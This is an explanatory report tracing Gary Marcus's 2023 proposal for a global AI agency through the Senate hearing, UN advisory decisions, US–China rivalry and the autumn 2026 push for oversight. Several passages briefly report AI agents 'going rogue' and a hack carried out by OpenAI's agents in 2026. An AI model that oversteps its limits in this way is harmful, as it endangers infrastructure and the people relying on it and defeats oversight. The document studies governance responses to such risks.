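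The hearing was a success for Marcus, who called it in many ways the highlight of his career, but only a modest one for the proposed international agency. The senators were polite about the idea but asked mostly about domestic regulation. Congress has still not created the American agency that Altman, Graham, Welch and Marcus all said they wanted.

### Who else supported an agency

Six days later, OpenAI published a plan for a superintelligence agency. The plan left most of the problems raised in the Economist article to individual countries, confirming how much Altman and Marcus disagreed.

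Marcus wrote that, after sitting three feet from Altman throughout the testimony, he thought Altman was at least partly sincere and not merely trying to keep out small competitors. But he argued that Altman's sincerity did not matter and government rules did, because Microsoft reportedly had access to OpenAI's models and could race ahead whatever Altman wanted.

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, called for a CERN for AI and something like an IAEA for AI. Marcus found this "incredibly gratifying", since his 2017 proposal for a CERN for AI had attracted little interest. Sunak probably came closer to the 2023 proposal than any other head of government, because his two bodies would have covered both research and oversight. His AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November produced a declaration that the United States and China both signed, and led to the International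 AI Safety Report, but it did not create a laboratory or an inspectorate.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported OpenAI's idea of an IAEA-like agency for AI soon after its publication, according to the Carnegie Endowment. He added that only member states, not UN staff, can create such an agency, a caveat that has turned out to be important.

As Nabil points out, the leaders who wanted a global agency wanted different kinds. Sunak favoured a research laboratory like CERN, while Altman favoured a body like the IAEA that would enforce rules. A count of prominent people who supported "an international agency for AI" in mid-2023 would therefore have overstated how much they agreed.

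Marcus also sought support in private. Fox News' *AI expert taps UN officials*, published about a month after his TED talk, reports that he was consulting people at the UN and UNESCO. He said that much of the work had to happen behind the scenes because there were so many parties to please. He described "a lot of interest" from unnamed governments and from people volunteering to help. He also wanted the agency to listen to the public, because an international organisation "can't just be wealthy and high-prestige people making decisions for everybody else", and had held a discussion on Twitter as an experiment.

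Marcus called the progress "spectacular" but said there was still a very long way to go. Only the second judgement has held up, as no government or UN body is known to have adopted the plan as a result of these talks. Two months later he launched CATAI, which he could do without anyone else's agreement.

### The October 2023 paper

Hinton made his remark about collaboration more specific in October 2023, when he, Yoshua Bengio and 22 others published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a short paper addressed largely to governments and AI companies. Marcus saw the paper as an echo of the proposal he and Reuel had made six months earlier.

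The paper resembles the proposal in two ways. It treats research and regulation as parts of one task, and asks companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It also calls for international governance as well as national rules, arguing that companies and countries in a race will cut corners if they act alone.

The paper does not propose a single global agency, however. It leaves most enforcement to national institutions with technical expertise and the authority to act quickly, which would work together on international agreements. It also goes much further than Marcus and Reuel did on regulatory powers, proposing that governments be able to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and halt it if worrying abilities appear. Marcus could reasonably see the paper as support for his diagnosis and for combining research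 with rules, but it offers only weak support for the agency itself.

Marcus may have found the paper's author list more encouraging than its text. The list included Andrew Yao and several other scholars at Chinese universities, at a time when the American and Chinese governments were barely cooperating on technology. Scientists in both countries could agree on what to ask for, but they still had to persuade their governments.

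### Why the doubters thought it would fail

About seven months after *The Economist* published the proposal, it ran a sceptical article by Siegele, *A global agency to oversee AI is a tall order*. He wrote that setting up such an agency would be as complex as the technology, and that international bodies often start small. CERN began in unused offices at the University of Copenhagen, and the IAEA worked out of a Viennese hotel until 1979. ICAO, he wrote, spent decades in discussion before it began to set air-traffic rules.

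The ICAO example is wrong, or at least badly exaggerated. ICAO's council adopted international rules of the air in 1948, four years after the founding convention. CERN had its first particle accelerator running in 1957, five years after its Copenhagen offices opened. Both organisations started small and still did useful work within about five years. But five years is a long time in AI, and an agency founded in the month the article appeared would not have turned five until 2028.

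Siegele expected governments to decide during 2024 whether they wanted a standard-setter like ICAO, a research centre like CERN or a "nuclear cop" like the IAEA. They chose none of them. The UN body they created is most like the IPCC, a model Coons had suggested to Marcus.

A more fundamental reason for doubt is rivalry between the United States and China. The journalist Robert Wright set out the problem three days after the proposal appeared, in a newsletter that was sympathetic to it. Wright (2023), in *The world's very big AI test*, argues that AI is a textbook case for global rules even without any exotic scenario, because of two features it already had:

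- Harm can spread across borders. His example is a criminal who unleashes bots that hack computers and get better at it as they move from one machine to the next.
- Each country has a reason not to restrain its own AI while others do not restrain theirs, since it might fall behind economically or militarily.

Two countries deciding whether to restrain their AI companies would both be safer if both did. But if one expects the other to hold back, it can gain an advantage by racing, and if it expects the other to race, it does not want to be the only one holding back. Both countries therefore race. A binding agreement can prevent this, but only if each can check that the other is complying.

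Wright thought verification would be hard because AI research is difficult to monitor, and the two governments seemed to him set on more hostility and less communication. The one good sign he saw was that training a large model takes a huge amount of computing over a long period, which is difficult to hide. Later verification proposals rely on the same fact, and they too have trouble with systems like Wright's hacking bots once somebody has trained them.

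His argument has held up in one respect, because the agent incidents of 2026 crossed borders. It also explains why good reasons for an agency are not enough to create one, since each government is most tempted to defect where the case for cooperation is strongest.

The academics Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi argued in *International Affairs* in 2024 that an ambitious new institution would be hard to create because AI was central to competition between states, existing international institutions worked badly, and governments disagreed about which problems came first. They thought it more realistic to strengthen the loose collection of bodies that already dealt with AI, which is roughly what the Carnegie Endowment predicted.

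The United States and China have since behaved much as these writers expected. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to take central control of AI. Two months earlier China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai. The US government opposes global control in general, so it is unlikely to accept it from a body in Shanghai, and China has as much reason to distrust the US-led forum that Altman proposed in July 2026.

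An agency may still be possible. The United States and the Soviet Union both approved the IAEA's statute in 1956, when they were far more hostile to each other than the United States and China are now. But Washington and Beijing have not yet found a common interest in AI as strong as the superpowers' interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

### What the UN decided

In October 2023 Guterres appointed a United Nations advisory body on AI, which included people from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as well as officials, academics and campaigners. This was close to the mix of governments, companies and society that Marcus and Reuel had asked for. The body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024.

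Members of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI agreed with much of Marcus and Reuel's diagnosis. They shared the 2023 concern about a patchwork of rules, warning that poor coordination could split the world into "disconnected and incompatible AI governance regimes", and they had better evidence for it. Of seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN, they found that seven countries took part in all and 118 took part in none. Many countries' lack of a say in making the rules was therefore as much a problem as inconsistency between the rules.

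They nevertheless decided not to recommend an agency at that stage. They thought governments might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if AI's risks became more serious and more concentrated. Until then, they preferred lighter arrangements that could start sooner. They proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network to build expertise in poorer countries, a global fund and a framework for data, with a small UN office to coordinate them.

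This was a reasonable decision for 2024, when governments would probably have refused anything stronger. Its weakness is that an agency takes years to set up, so governments that wait until the risks are serious and concentrated will start building one when they already need it. Marcus and Reuel had given much the same reason for saying there was little time to waste.

The UN has since carried out the first two recommendations. The Global Digital Compact, a global agreement of September 2024, mandated the panel and the dialogue, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*, and the General Assembly set them up in August 2025. Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, describes the meetings that followed in New York in late September, where the Security Council and the General Assembly heard officials and company executives discuss closer international scrutiny of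 AI.

Guterres told the governments there that all of them would now have "a seat at the table of AI" (United Nations' transcript of the speech), which 118 countries had lacked. At a summit in India in February 2026, he announced that the panel's 40 experts had been appointed and said he hoped they would replace "hype and fear" with shared evidence, as UN India's *India AI Impact Summit* reports. The General Assembly had approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

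That vote shows that a panel reviewing evidence can go ahead over Washington's objections, because it needs only experts and a modest budget. But an agency that audits chatbots needs access to companies that are mostly American, and 117 votes will not secure that access.

### The autumn of 2026

Pressure for stronger rules rose sharply after the agent incidents of 2026. Democracy Now! reported that more than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace" the most advanced systems. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing for a slowdown across the leading companies. PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected the calls for greater oversight.

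Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI, in warning about AI safety, seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules (PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026)). Marcus had worried about this in June 2023.

On 29 September Trump met executives at the White House and signed a voluntary accord with their companies. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The auditors will therefore start work before anyone has settled what they should check against, a gap that Marcus and Reuel's agency was meant to fill.

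The accord brings outside audits closer than any earlier American step did, but the companies choose and pay the auditors, who therefore have a reason to please them. It also covers only six American companies, so it doesn't address Chinese models or help a government decide whether to trust an American one.

In late November Guterres asked for much more. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he called on countries to develop a globally inclusive framework for managing AI's risks within a year, and warned that humanity needed international oversight to be sure of keeping control of the technology. Two years earlier his own advisers had decided it was too soon for a body with enforcement powers. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will inherit the deadline.

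Burnham proposed a Manchester Compact within a week of Guterres's appeal. The compact has a better chance of early agreement in one way, because the G20 is small and includes both the United States and China. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could block it, and most of the 118 countries that the UN's advisers worried about are not members in their own right.

The table matches each of these steps to the part of the 2023 proposal that it comes closest to.

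| Official step | Closest function in the 2023 proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Experts who advise governments | The panel reviews research and reports at intervals. It does not build tools or give quick guidance. |
| UN Global Dialogue | Bringing governments, companies and society together | Delegates talk and the chairs write a summary. They do not adopt rules. |
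| White House accord | Auditing AI systems | It is voluntary and American, and the companies hire the auditors. |
| Guterres's framework | Global rules, with somebody to oversee them | It is an appeal to governments, with a deadline. |
| Manchester Compact | Common rules and independent checks | It is a proposal to about 20 members, and its limits on bad actors go beyond the article's tasks. |

The UN's steps are global but have no power over companies, while the White House accord applies to companies but is not global. The two proposals from November would apply to companies worldwide if governments accepted them, but none has yet done so.

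None of these steps includes measuring misinformation, the task Marcus and Reuel described in most detail. The panel discusses misinformation but does not collect data on it. The omission is not surprising, because any official count of falsehoods quickly meets the free-speech objection. National institutes in Britain and elsewhere do build technical tools for auditing, but they answer to their own governments.

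### Marcus in 2026

Marcus did not think the White House accord was good enough. PBS News interviewed him on the evening of the executives' meeting for *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). In the same broadcast, PBS reported Trump's view that AI was transforming the economy and that the United States could not afford to lose its lead over China. Altman had warned the Senate in 2023 that regulation could slow American companies and let China progress faster, and Trump was now using a similar argument against calls for stronger safeguards.

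In *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, Brangham and Norris interviewed Marcus at the end of August about the hack by OpenAI's agents. On 5 October he returned to the same programme and went further, warning that AI would cause deaths. In *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, Moriarty (2026) reports his view that letting the companies police themselves leaves infrastructure vulnerable. Five days later he repeated his demand for a recall of open-ended agents.

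Marcus still thinks, much as he did in 2023, that the systems are unreliable, that companies will not fix them unprompted and that outsiders have to check. But the remedies he pressed for that autumn were American, and much closer to the list he gave Senator Kennedy than to the plan in *The Economist*. He may not have given up on a global agency, since he told Durbin that the United States should lead in creating one, but his choice of remedies suggests that he saw Washington as the place where somebody could act in time. In 2023 he had asked the Senate for an agency with the authority to recall products. Congress had not created it when he wanted a recall in 2026, so he had to make his case to the administration that had just signed the accord.
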